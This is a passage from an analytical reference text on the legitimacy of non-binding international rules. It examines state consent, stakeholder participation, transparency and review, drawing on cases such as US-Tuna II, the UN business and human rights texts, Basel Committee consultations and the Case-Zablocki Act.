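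A company that makes a promise about its own conduct restricts only itself and claims no authority over others. Legitimacy becomes a question when the promise starts to function as a rule. A government may decide not to legislate because companies have made a voluntary commitment, or large customers may demand that every supplier make the same one. The wording of the commitment then matters almost as much to the people exposed to the risk as the wording of a law would have.

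### The argument from state consent

If non-binding rules do need a justification, the traditional place to look for one is the consent of states. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule is legitimate if the people subject to it have agreed to it.
2. A government can give this agreement on behalf of its people.
3. Governments give it freely.
4. Therefore, a rule is legitimate if states have consented to it.

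Many lawyers would add that a rule without state consent is not legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane call this the "International Legal Pedigree View", since a rule's legitimacy then depends on its legal origin.

The claim that governments can consent for their people is the easiest to attack. Many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the consent of such a government cannot make an institution legitimate, because the government has no legitimacy to pass on. Palosaari notes that most of the world's population lives under autocracies, even though a slight majority of countries are democracies.

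Democracies have a milder form of the problem. Officials make many decisions that voters never hear about, and each international body moves decisions another step away from voters. An elected government also answers to its own citizens, not to the foreigners its decisions affect. Buchanan and Keohane worry that, because democracies tend to be rich, a system that relied only on their consent could work against the world's poorest people.

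Governments also do not always agree freely. A small democracy can in theory stay out of the WTO, but its economy would suffer heavily. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Richard Steinberg on the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, in which poor countries' alternatives were so unattractive that they consented in name only.

Pauwelyn and colleagues object to the idea that agreement is enough to make a rule legitimate. Two unelected leaders can make a treaty in a five-minute back-room conversation, and it is as binding as one that followed five years of public consultation. Under international law, a treaty's binding force does not depend on who took part, whether the process was fair or whether the result makes sense. They also think the consent requirement is too strict in another respect, because a single government can block a rule that nearly everyone else needs, for example on climate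 change.

The best argument for requiring every state's consent is that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this requirement would give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from strong states acting outside institutions than inside them, where weak states outnumber strong ones. Their reply is convincing for an organisation with nearly universal membership, but less so for the small clubs of rich countries that write much of the world's soft law. A country outside such a club has no vote in it, and the right to refuse the club's rules may be its only protection.

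Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but they do not consider that consent sufficient. Soft law often has trouble meeting this requirement because parliaments generally do not vote on it.

### Stakeholder consensus as an alternative

Pauwelyn and colleagues do not think that soft law has to make excuses for this. They contrast the "thin state consent" behind treaties with a "thick stakeholder consensus" that they see emerging among standard-setting bodies and networks of regulators. Stakeholders are all those with an interest in a rule, including companies, campaigners and technical experts. The argument has three premises:

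1. The law of treaties asks only whether states agreed.
2. Good informal bodies ask for more: a respected author, an open and neutral procedure, and a text of good quality that wins broad acceptance.
3. These qualities give people better reasons to accept a rule than its legal form does.

It follows that a non-binding rule can be more legitimate than a treaty.

The description of treaty law is accurate, as the case of the memorandum between Kenya and Somalia shows. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets the legal minimum for treaties against the best practice of informal bodies. Many treaties are negotiated openly for years and put to a vote in parliament, even though international law does not require this. And no general rule stops an informal body from writing its standards in secret.

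The evidence that informal bodies ask for more comes from a two-year project with over 40 scholars and 30 case studies. Pauwelyn and colleagues give the example of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting on internet policy. In 2010 it had 1,451 participants, of whom 24 per cent represented governments, 23 per cent the private sector, 22 per cent technical and academic communities, and 21 per cent civil society. The groups were well balanced, but the forum adopts no binding output. It mainly hosts discussions, which may influence other bodies' decisions. Companies and governments have less reason to fight over seats at a meeting that decides nothing, so the forum's openness does not show that a body with real power would be equally open.

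The same article contains several counterexamples. The ICH gave the pharmaceutical industry an equal place beside regulators and left out patients' and consumers' organisations. Critics of Basel II, an international standard for bank capital, said banks and regulators from rich countries had shaped it. The Kimberley scheme against trade in conflict diamonds includes campaign groups as well as the diamond industry, but nobody represented small-scale miners, who may find its rules much harder to follow than a company like De Beers does.

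These cases show that stakeholder consensus depends on who chooses the stakeholders. Standard-setters such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. No single participant has a veto, so everyone has a reason to compromise. But someone has to decide which interests are concerned and which are important. If a body's founders decide this, they can produce a consensus by choosing whom to invite.

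Open invitations do not fully solve the problem. A large company can pay specialists to attend every meeting for years, while a patients' group may have one volunteer, and no fixed rule sets how much weight each should have. Elections have an advantage here because every vote counts the same and voters can remove the people who made a bad decision. The lawyer Philip Alston warned in 1997 that new forms of cooperation could replace governments with special interest groups, and that decisions would move into private meetings. Pauwelyn and colleagues consider their thick consensus the opposite of what Alston described, but whether they are right depends on the particular body.

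Informal rules may also favor powerful states. The three lawyers acknowledged in their 2011 paper that strong states may find a way out of an informal commitment when it becomes inconvenient, while weak states may be as constrained as they would be by a treaty.

Pauwelyn and colleagues, who do not claim that informal rules are always better, propose a "calibrated" approach in which accountability depends on a rule's subject and impact, not on whether it is formally binding. In their case studies, accountability was a major issue for drug testing and bank capital, but not for practices that reduce disaster risk. They would combine domestic and international controls before, during and after a rule is made, with particular attention to outsiders the rule affects. They also want parliaments to have at least some oversight of any international cooperation that affects public policy or individual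 freedom.

This is a weaker claim than the headline about superior legitimacy, but it is easier to defend.

### When expertise and results might be enough

A rival view is that wide participation is often unnecessary. Output legitimacy, which comes from how well a rule works, has a long history in technical fields. The United States government, for example, directs its agencies to use standards from private standard-setting bodies instead of writing their own, for reasons of cost, expertise and effectiveness. Internet engineers have the motto "rough consensus and running code", meaning that they accept a standard because it works and revise it if it does not.

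On this view, a code of conduct that industry experts wrote among themselves could be legitimate without any public consultation. The experts know the technology best, and a larger group might only take longer and produce a vaguer text. The argument is strong if everyone wants the same thing. For example, hardly anyone outside the industry minds who chose the size of shipping containers, as long as they fit.

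Expertise is a much weaker basis for legitimacy when a rule distributes costs and risks between groups. ICH guidance allowed companies to give patients in a clinical trial's control group a placebo instead of a proven treatment. Companies often run such trials in developing countries to save money. Pauwelyn and colleagues write that patients died whom existing treatments could have saved, and that developing countries might have prevented this if they had helped to write the guidance. Their source for the deaths is a 1997 article about HIV trials, which is weak evidence of the guidance's own effects. Still, pharmacologists cannot determine from their expertise alone how much risk a patient in a control group should bear.

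Legitimacy also requires visible results. Buchanan and Keohane include results in their standard, which has three substantive criteria. An institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and must have integrity, meaning that its conduct broadly matches its declared procedures and goals. Their example of failed integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks and UN bodies did not follow their own accountability rules.

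Outsiders usually lack the information to apply these criteria, but they can more easily see whether an institution answers reasonable requests for information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat openness as a proxy for meeting the criteria. In a footnote to *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, they compare this to buying a used car, where the buyer may fairly assume that something is wrong if the seller refuses to let a mechanic look at the car.

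A code written by industry experts could therefore perhaps be legitimate without wide participation, but not without disclosure and outside checks. Someone outside the industry must be able to confirm the results on which the code's legitimacy depends. This is especially hard if the code is meant to prevent rare disasters, because ten years without an accident may show that the code works or that the companies were lucky.

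### How the literature arrives at participation, transparency and review

Soft law made up more than a tenth of all EU law as of 2004, and the European Parliament has complained since the 1960s that other institutions bypass it. Petropoulou Ionescu and Eliantonio derive their criteria for legitimate soft law from three theories of democracy. Liberal theories focus on limiting power and protecting individuals from it. Republican theories emphasise active citizens who shape common rules together. In deliberative theories, a decision is legitimate if it results from open, reasoned discussion among equals.

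They then looked for demands that more than one of the theories supports, with an eye to the known weaknesses of soft law. This gave them four standards:

| Standard | Theories that support it | Possible signs that a text meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary involvement | Liberal, republican, deliberative | Members of parliament help to make the text, or parliament can control it afterwards |
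| Transparency | Liberal, republican, deliberative | Clear authorship, accessible documents, translations |
| Participatory quality | Republican, deliberative | Open and inclusive opportunities to take part |
| Reviewability | Liberal, republican | Courts can review the text, or parliament can control it afterwards |

The importance of each standard depends on the type of text. Petropoulou Ionescu and Eliantonio think review by courts is most urgent for guidance on how to interpret the law, because such guidance is most likely to have legal effects. Public participation matters more for texts that steer policy in a new direction. They acknowledge that meeting these standards can make soft law slower and less efficient, and they would accept some of that loss.

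Their scheme fits the EU because the EU has a parliament and a court. There is no world parliament to consider summit declarations, and company codes don't go to any parliament. National parliaments can fill some of the gap if governments tell them about non-binding texts. Outside the EU, the remaining standards are transparency, participation and review, which anyone who writes such a text could try to meet.

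Administrative lawyers drew nearly the same list from their own field. In most democracies, administrative law controls unelected officials by making them publish their plans, listen to objections, give reasons and submit to review. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued that similar principles were developing for global regulators. They defined global administrative law as the mechanisms, principles and practices that make these regulators accountable, particularly through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. In *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, Kingsbury (2020) traces the label to academic initiatives of the early 2000s.

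The approach is useful here because it also covers private bodies. Kingsbury et al. (2005), in *Global Governance as Administration*, observe that the Forest Stewardship Council, a private organisation that certifies timber, faces the same demands for consultation, reasons and review as other global regulators. Esty (2006) compiled a "toolbox" of practical measures, including rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of lobbying, audits, and "notice and comment", under which a regulator publishes a draft and invites comments before it decides.

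Pauwelyn and colleagues doubt that administrative principles can cover everything, and point out that the G20, where heads of state meet, is not an administrative body. Administrative law assumes that politicians set the goals and officials carry them out. A well-run consultation on the details will not settle a dispute about the goals.

For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability requires standards, information about whether an institution has met them, and the ability to impose penalties if it has not. The World Bank has traditionally been very accountable in this sense, but to its biggest donors, which does little for the people living with its projects. Outsiders must therefore be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who may hold the institution to account, and the institution must be able to change those terms. This adds regular revision to the usual requirements for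 legitimacy.

The agreement between these writers is a little less impressive than it looks, because Buchanan and Keohane cite Kingsbury and colleagues, and they all draw on the practice of liberal democracies. A government that rejects liberal democracy could reasonably ask why liberal democratic standards should apply to everyone. One answer is that people ignored by a rule-maker tend to make the same complaints whatever their theory of government. The ICH changed its rules in 2012 after such complaints. It removed the industry's veto and equal standing, published more technical documents and involved more countries.

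### Six test questions

The criteria can be condensed into six questions. They are this reference's own summary, and no court or international body has adopted them in this form. An "adherent" is a state, organisation or company that has declared it will follow the text.

1. Could those affected influence the draft?
2. Can others join on equal terms?
3. Is there one public, authoritative text and list of adherents?
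4. Must adherents publish comparable reports?
5. Does an outsider check conduct and hear complaints?
6. Is there a fixed procedure for revision and withdrawal?

Questions 1 and 2 are about participation, 3 and 4 about transparency, and 5 and 6 about review. None of them covers whether the text works or whether its content is morally acceptable, so a harmful or useless code could in principle do well on all six, although its faults would be harder to hide.

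Legitimacy is mostly a matter of degree. Buchanan and Keohane call their three substantive criteria "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, because an institution's claim to legitimacy grows with the number of criteria it meets and how fully it meets them. Petropoulou Ionescu and Eliantonio likewise speak of higher and lower degrees of legitimacy. Schmidt and Wood warn against treating procedural criteria as boxes to tick, partly because they can conflict. For instance, Palosaari notes that negotiators may find it easier to give up a bad position in a closed meeting, and that too many participants turn a discussion into a series of speeches. A rule negotiated in a closed session can therefore still be legitimate if the drafters published the draft beforehand and explained the result afterwards.

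Question 3 comes closest to a necessary condition. If outsiders cannot find out what the text says or who has accepted it, they cannot judge the adherents' conduct and have nothing definite to complain about or revise. The other questions matter more when the rule has a greater impact. A recommendation on file formats does not need inspectors or a complaints office, but if a government accepts an industry code in place of a law on dangerous products, a weak answer to any of the six questions is a serious objection.

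## Participation: who must have a say

Participation consists of a chance to influence an instrument during drafting and a right to join it on equal terms. Either can exist without the other. A government that signs a code ten years after others wrote it takes on commitments it had no part in shaping. A campaign group may persuade drafters to change half the text of an agreement that only states can join.

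### Being present, being consulted and having a vote

Attending a meeting does not guarantee influence over it. Observers learn what the members are planning and can talk to them informally, but the members can ignore what they say.

Consultation lets outsiders comment on a draft, but the drafters can ignore the comments unless their own rules require an answer. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors write capital standards, invited comments from around the world while developing Basel II. Critics still complained that rich countries had shaped it.

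Participants are harder to ignore when they have a vote. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers with equal voting weight, and gives northern and southern members equal weight within each chamber. Yet Pauwelyn and colleagues report a continuing divide between North and South over representation and over who obtains the Council's certificates.

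The right to join can also be partial. Only "strategically important" jurisdictions can become full members of the Financial Action Task Force, although its blacklist covers non-members too. Other countries can contribute through eight regional bodies.

How much say people should have in a text depends on how it will affect them. A government that others will penalise for departing from a standard has a good claim to a vote on it. Patients, or people who live near a chemical plant, cannot realistically all vote on a technical code, but they have a good claim to see the draft, comment on it and get a reply to their comments.

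### Six principles from trade law

Trade law contains one of the most detailed official statements of what fair participation requires. In 2000 the committee that oversees the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) agreed by consensus on six principles for bodies that write international standards. All WTO members sit on this committee. The agreement covers product rules, such as safety requirements and labels, that can keep foreign goods out of a market.

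| Principle | What a standard-setting body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce new work early, publish drafts, allow time for written comments and take them into account, and publish the finished standard promptly |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members without discrimination, and let them take part at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Give all of them a meaningful opportunity to contribute, favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting arguments |
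| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments, and review standards that have become outdated |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries to take part in practice, for example through technical assistance |

Openness, impartiality and the development dimension bear most directly on participation. The development dimension concerns countries that have the right to attend but cannot afford to send an engineer, a problem that formal openness does not solve. Transparency is a precondition for participation because people cannot comment on a draft they have not seen.

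These principles matter because a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. The TBT Agreement defines compliance with a "standard" as voluntary, but article 2.4 requires governments that regulate a product to use any relevant international standard as a basis for their rules, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. Under article 2.5, a regulation that pursues certain legitimate aims and follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a government that challenges it must prove otherwise.

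Peru used article 2.4 against the European Communities in a case that ended in 2002. A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-standards body, had a voluntary standard that let sellers use the name for other species, including Peru's, if they added a qualifying word. The European Communities lost because they had not based their regulation on the Codex standard.

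Governments often argue about which standards count as international. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) reviews the 364 trade concerns that governments had raised in the WTO's TBT Committee up to November 2012. International standards came up in 129 of them, and in around 90 per cent of those, one government questioned or challenged how another had used a standard.

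Some of these disputes were about who had written the standard, and how. The United States objected to European rules for grading olive oil because they followed the International Olive Council, whose standards, it said, reflected only the views of European and Mediterranean countries. When other governments complained that American rules on transporting lithium batteries by air were stricter than those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United States replied that ICAO had ignored relevant science. ICAO also decides by vote, not consensus. In both cases the United States had a commercial or regulatory reason to reject the standard anyway. Procedural principles are useful to governments that simply dislike a standard as well as to those unfairly left out of writing it.

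The principles have also influenced treaties outside the WTO. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018) looked for them in 260 regional agreements in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* They called the principles arguably the committee's most important decision in more than 20 years.

### The tuna case

The leading ruling on openness is the WTO's *United States* (2012), usually known as *US–Tuna II*. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and some crews catch them by chasing the dolphins and surrounding both with a net. The United States refused its "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught there by this method, which Mexico's fleet used. Mexico wanted American shops to accept the label of the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a treaty both countries had joined. That label allowed the method as long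 as no dolphins were seen to die.

Mexico's argument under article 2.4 was as follows:

1. The AIDCP's definition of "dolphin-safe" is a relevant international standard.
2. WTO members must base their technical regulations on such a standard unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate.
3. The AIDCP standard would be effective and appropriate for what the United States wants to achieve.
4. The United States did not base its labelling rules on it.
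5. Therefore, the United States has violated the TBT Agreement.

The panel that first heard the case accepted everything except the claim that the standard would achieve the American aims, so the United States won on article 2.4. It still appealed the finding that the AIDCP definition was an international standard, presumably because it did not want other small treaty groups to gain the same power over its regulations.

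The Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in WTO disputes, held that an international standard must come from an international standardizing body. The body must have "recognized activities in standardization" and must let every WTO member's relevant bodies join. The Appellate Body rejected several US arguments about what counts as recognized activities, and held that the standardizing body need not be a formal organisation or have standard-setting as its main task, and that developing a single standard may be enough.

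To interpret "open" in the binding treaty, the judges used the committee's six principles, which only set out what standard-setters "should" do. An earlier panel had called the principles a "policy statement of preference". The Appellate Body gave them more weight because all WTO members had adopted them by consensus, after the treaty and to clarify it. They could therefore count as a "subsequent agreement" on what the treaty means.

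The judges concluded from the principle of openness that a body must be open at every stage of a standard's development. The body's rules for joining must not put any WTO member at a disadvantage, formally or in practice.

The AIDCP failed this test. During the original signature period, states whose vessels fished for tuna in the area could join. Afterwards a state could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a "formality" and pointed out that no other country had expressed an interest. The judges replied that an invitation is a formality only if it follows automatically once a country asks to join, and Mexico had not shown that it did. The AIDCP was therefore not an international standardizing body, and its definition was not an international standard.

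The United States had also complained that governments without a fishing fleet could not join, even if they had an interest in consumers or conservation. The judges agreed that a standard-setting body must not privilege particular interests. This principle matters in other industries too, because a body can be open to every company in an industry and still exclude most of the people its standard affects.

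Despite the ruling on openness, the Appellate Body found that the American labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna, because they were stricter about the risks to dolphins from fishing in the eastern Pacific than from fishing elsewhere.

### What an invitation-only body lacks

If existing members must all agree on each invitation, any of them can keep a newcomer out. Outsiders then have no assured way to help revise the text, however much it affects their trade. This is particularly serious for international standards because article 2.4 applies to all WTO members, including those that had no part in writing the standard. The Appellate Body therefore reasoned that recognition by the participants alone may not be enough, and that the more countries take part, the easier it is to conclude that a body's work is recognised. The G7, a closed group of seven rich countries, has the same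 weakness when it writes codes for others to follow.

In *Tuna*, a comment on the ruling, Pauwelyn observed that the WTO would fail its own test, because a country can join only if the existing members agree by consensus. He also saw the ruling as support for his view that informal standards must meet higher requirements than treaties. The comparison with the WTO does little to weaken the ruling, because a country outside the WTO is not bound by its agreements, whereas a WTO member outside the AIDCP would have had to use the AIDCP's standard. It is reasonable to demand more openness from a body whose rules apply to non-members.

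The ruling leaves the position of private bodies unclear. Unlike the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the TBT Agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. The Appellate Body inferred that the treaty was also meant to encourage new bodies. It did not say that a standard-setter has to be an intergovernmental organisation. Weiss (2016), writing on the website of ASTM International, a private American standards organisation, argues that a body's process matters, not its name. ASTM has an obvious interest in this reading, but the six principles support it.

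Still, a private body would have to show that its membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members and that governments or national standards bodies recognise its work. The judges did not explain how this applies to an organisation whose members are individuals or companies. They also did not decide whether an international standard must rest on consensus or be available to the public, because the United States had not appealed on those points. An industry group that admits new members only when its founders agree would probably fail for the same reason as the AIDCP. The TBT Agreement covers products and how they are made, but not services, so many codes of conduct fall outside it, however open the bodies that wrote them are.

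### Two UN texts on business and human rights

Participation can also affect whether governments adopt a text. The UN produced two texts on what companies should do about human rights. Governments declined to adopt the draft Norms of 2003 but endorsed the Guiding Principles of 2011.

The draft Norms came from the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a group of 26 independent experts that reported to the Commission on Human Rights, whose members were states. The Sub-Commission set up a five-member working group in 1998. In 1999 the group asked Weissbrodt for a draft, and he wrote the first version. Weissbrodt and Kruger (2003) give a first-hand account of the drafting in *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*.

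The experts consulted companies, unions, campaign groups and scholars at a seminar in March 2001, and in 2002 the Sub-Commission invited comments from governments, businesses and others. In March 2003 several non-governmental organisations (NGOs) held a seminar at which the working group responded to each issue they raised. Weissbrodt and Kruger mention no equivalent seminar for companies that year. After the NGO seminar, the five experts met in private to agree on a draft. The Sub-Commission approved the Norms on 13 August 2003.

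Many NGOs were enthusiastic about the Norms. Amnesty International submitted a list of 58 that supported them, and Human Rights Watch called them the most comprehensive and authoritative standard on corporate responsibility. Business was hostile. In a joint paper in March 2004, the International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce argued that only states have duties under international human rights law (IOE and ICC 2004). They objected that the Norms would make companies pay reparations, have national courts apply the text, and oblige businesses to "secure the fulfilment" of rights as vague as the right to development.

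IOE and ICC also attacked the procedure. In a restricted 2001 paper, the working group had acknowledged that guidelines for companies raised "difficult issues" about the human rights obligations of non-state actors, which needed further study. According to the two organisations, the experts removed this admission from later versions and never dealt with the issues.

Governments were not persuaded. In the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Responsibilities of transnational corporations and related business enterprises* (2004), a draft decision of 15 April, 13 governments found "useful elements" in the Norms but wanted the Commission to affirm that the Norms had "no legal standing" and that the Sub-Commission should not monitor companies. In its final decision on 20 April, the Commission affirmed that it had not requested the Norms, as the International Commission of Jurists' *The Norms on transnational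 corporations and the role of the Sub-Commission* (2004) records. It also asked for a new report on existing standards, this time in consultation with states, companies, unions and NGOs.

In 2005 the UN appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, as the Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights. Ruggie held consultations around the world and first proposed a general framework: states must protect human rights, companies should respect them, and victims need access to a remedy. The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, unanimously welcomed the framework in 2008 and asked for practical guidance. CSRwire's *Public consultation on draft U.N. Guiding Principles for Business and Human Rights* reports that an online consultation on the draft drew input from 120 countries. Governments also gave feedback at an informal session in January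 2011.

*The corporate responsibility to respect human rights*, a guide to the Principles, reports that Ruggie consulted affected individuals and communities as well as organisations, and that companies and others tried out some of the proposals in practice. Ruggie submitted the final text in March 2011 (Ruggie, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 2011), and the Council endorsed it on 16 June (UNDP, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 2011).

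The Guiding Principles were less demanding of business than the Norms, so their success may not be due to wider participation alone. When Ruggie presented them to the Council in May 2011, he said that their contribution did not lie in creating new obligations under international law. Weissbrodt and Kruger, by contrast, had described the Norms as the first "nonvoluntary" initiative of their kind. Companies therefore had much less reason to oppose Ruggie's text, and governments had less reason to fear it.

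Earlier attempts support this rival explanation. In the 1970s and 1980s, governments themselves negotiated a UN code of conduct for transnational corporations but never adopted it, so being left out cannot have been the reason. Meanwhile, the OECD in 1976 and the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1977 adopted voluntary texts on the same subject.

However, procedure also affects content. Companies and governments with real influence on a draft will use it to remove what they most dislike, so Ruggie's consultations may partly explain why his text was milder. A more open procedure might also have forced the Sub-Commission to answer the question about companies' legal obligations before it approved the Norms. The comparison suggests that it is risky to write a text without the governments that have to adopt it. It does not show that wide consultation would have saved the Norms, or that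 the more widely accepted text was better for victims of corporate abuse.

### Attendance and influence

A list of who attended the meetings can prove little about an instrument's legitimacy, although organisers often use one to defend it. The Internet Governance Forum is an example, with attendance almost evenly balanced between the different groups in 2010. Its 56-member advisory group is also mixed. These groups nominate its members, with attention to geography and gender.

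The attendance figures are good evidence that none of the main groups was shut out, but they don't record who set the agenda, who spoke or who changed anyone's mind. Each meeting ends with a text from the chair rather than a rule, so researchers can't compare a draft standard with a final version to see whose proposals survived.

A better test of influence is whether the text changed. The draft Norms do quite well on this test, at least for NGOs. The American Association of Jurists and the Europe–Third World Centre (CETIM) met the drafters in March 2003. In CETIM's *Draft Norms on Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations* (2004), the two organisations called the approved text completely different from the first draft, in a positive sense, but still unsatisfactory because it left several essential matters unresolved. Consultation can offer about this much influence, but not control over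 the final text.

Outsiders can apply this test only if the drafters publish successive versions, preferably with the comments they received and their reasons for rejecting some of them. Even then the test is imperfect, because a company may have persuaded the drafters before they wrote anything down, and a comment that changed one word may have mattered more than one that changed a page.

### Are small groups better?

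Some people object that wide participation takes too long. A few governments or companies that know the subject can agree on a text in months, while a larger group may need years and produce a vaguer one. Pauwelyn and colleagues take this objection seriously, pointing out that a small group like the ICH could harmonise the requirements for new medicines more efficiently, and that this was still better than one American agency setting standards for everybody. Outsiders may also benefit, because they can use good standards without paying to develop them.

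The need for speed is a much stronger objection to giving everyone a vote on the first draft than to participation in general. A small group can write the draft and then publish it for comment, as the Basel Committee did. Letting others join afterwards on equal terms takes the drafters little time. If the matter is urgent, the group can adopt a provisional text and open the first revision to everyone affected. Urgency does not justify keeping later members out of the revisions, since the emergency will usually be over by then.

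Speed is also less valuable if others reject the result. Ruggie took six years to produce the Guiding Principles. The experts took about four to get from the request for a first draft to the approved Norms, but governments then started again.

Another objection is that NGOs are unelected and nobody can vote their leaders out. A group with a few hundred donors may claim to speak for millions of workers who have never heard of it. IOE and ICC made a related complaint about the Norms, that 26 private individuals were performing the functions of states and that campaigners closely connected to them were promoting the result as if it were authoritative. A list of 58 supporting organisations does not answer this, because it does not show how many people they represent or whether those people agree.

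But the employers' organisations were not elected by the public either, so they have no better claim than NGOs to represent it. They do have a better claim to represent businesses than most NGOs have to represent the victims of human rights abuses, because businesses are members and can leave. NGOs also disagree with each other, as the different reactions of Human Rights Watch and CETIM show, so drafters cannot treat any one of them as representing civil society as a whole.

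An NGO's lack of elections matters more when it has a vote than when it only advises. If it gives evidence or points out a flaw in a draft, the drafters can judge the argument on its merits, and it matters little who elected the person making it. At the ILO's annual conference, where non-government delegates do vote, each country has two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote separately. Governments must choose the non-government delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations of employers and workers, where these exist. Few campaign groups could meet such a standard, and it is not obvious which organisation would best represent, say, people at risk from a future accident.

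For texts that governments adopt, a sensible arrangement is therefore to let NGOs comment but leave the vote to states, to disclose who funds each group, and to consult the people affected directly where possible. The argument from elections is much weaker for a code that companies write themselves, because none of the drafters has a public mandate. Excluding NGOs would leave the companies alone to decide how much risk other people should bear.

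## Transparency: what must be published

A rule-maker needs to be open about the drafting of an instrument, the finished text and the conduct of its adherents, because openness about one does not make up for secrecy about another. For example, it can publish every draft of a code and never reveal whether anyone follows it, or publish detailed compliance reports on a code that insiders wrote in secret. Outsiders need to see the drafts, the comments and the reasons for rejecting comments. Once the instrument is finished, they need one authoritative text, a current list of adherents and someone responsible for maintaining both. They also need reports on adherents' conduct in a common format.

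### Drafts and comments

Under the WTO principles, standard-setters should take written comments into account. Outsiders could check whether the Basel Committee did so when it wrote its standard on banks' holdings of cryptoassets such as Bitcoin. The Committee published a discussion paper in December 2019 and a full proposal in June 2021, with three months for comments. In June 2022 it put out a revised proposal for another three months of comments. It posted the comment letters on its website, except where the sender had asked for confidentiality.

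The revised proposal included a fixed capital surcharge to cover weaknesses in the technology behind cryptoassets, and industry groups objected. In the final standard of December 2022, the Committee replaced the surcharge with a power for supervisors to impose one if they observe such weaknesses. It also raised the ceiling on the riskier cryptoassets from 1 to 2 per cent of a bank's core capital, with tougher treatment of anything above 1 per cent. Anyone who compares the comment letters with the drafts can see that the banks got part of what they wanted. The reasons a particular comment failed are harder to find, because the Committee explained its main changes but did not answer each letter.

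American administrative law is stricter on this point. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments for at least thirty days and address the significant ones, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *“Foreign Affairs” Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* explains. Rules that involve a foreign affairs function of the United States are exempt.

An open consultation can also attract no comments. In October 2023 the US State Department amended its rules on disclosing international agreements and invited comments. It promised in *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023) to address relevant ones in a later final rule, but received no comments. It still corrected a misleading passage that December, apparently on its own initiative. People can object to a published draft only if they hear about it and have time to read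 it.

### Who keeps the text

Treaties with many parties usually name a depositary, often a government or the head of an international organisation. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the depositary keeps the original text and issues certified copies. It receives signatures and ratifications, checks that they are in proper form and informs the other parties. It also announces when enough states have joined for the treaty to take effect, and registers the treaty with the UN. It must act impartially even if it is itself a party. The UN Secretary-General was the depositary for 507 multilateral treaties when Pauwelyn and colleagues counted them for their 2014 article. Anyone can look up in one place whether and when Peru, for example, joined one of these treaties.

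No general rule requires a non-binding text to have a depositary. The host of a summit often posts the text on its website, and participants post their own copies or translations. If the copies differ, as published versions of the Paris Call do, it may be unclear who can decide which one is right. A government may announce that it "supports" a declaration without anyone deciding whether this makes it an adherent. Another may stop following the text but stay on the list of adherents for years.

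The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act did not want a treaty, but they undertook to publish the text at home. They left the original with the government of Finland, which undertook to give each of them a true copy. Soviet newspapers printed the text, so when dissidents in Moscow formed a group in May 1976 to monitor whether their government was keeping its promises on human rights, they could hold the government to the exact wording.

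### The Case-Zablocki Act

United States law requires the publication of some non-binding texts. For its first fifty years, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 covered only binding agreements that the president had concluded without submitting them to the Senate. Congress passed it after discovering military agreements it had known nothing about. Pauwelyn and colleagues report that the number of agreements disclosed under the Act fell from 313 in 2006 to 203 in 2012, while informal cooperation between governments was growing.

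In December 2022, Congress extended the Act to cover "qualifying non-binding instruments", and the change took effect in September 2023. To qualify, an instrument must involve a foreign government, international organisation or other foreign entity. It must also either be reasonably likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or be the subject of a written request from the chair or the senior opposition member of the House or Senate foreign affairs committee. A pledge that the White House obtains only from American companies would therefore fall outside the Act.

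The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) lists factors for judging whether an instrument is significant. They include whether it starts a major new policy, affects the rights of people in the United States, costs public money, would require a change in the law, or is of interest to Congress or the public. Length and form are not decisive, and even a technical text can qualify.

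An agency that concludes such an instrument has 15 days to send it to the State Department, with any annexes and side letters. The department must report it to Congress by the end of the following month and publish it within 120 days after it takes effect. The department must also state the legal authority for the instrument. In most cases, agencies need not report texts from the regular work of bodies such as the UN and the G20 if the texts become public within 30 days.

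The Act has two larger gaps. First, it exempts any non-binding instrument that rests on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that, according to some scholars, this may exclude many instruments. Second, the Act requires officials to put oral binding agreements into writing but does not explicitly require this for oral non-binding ones.

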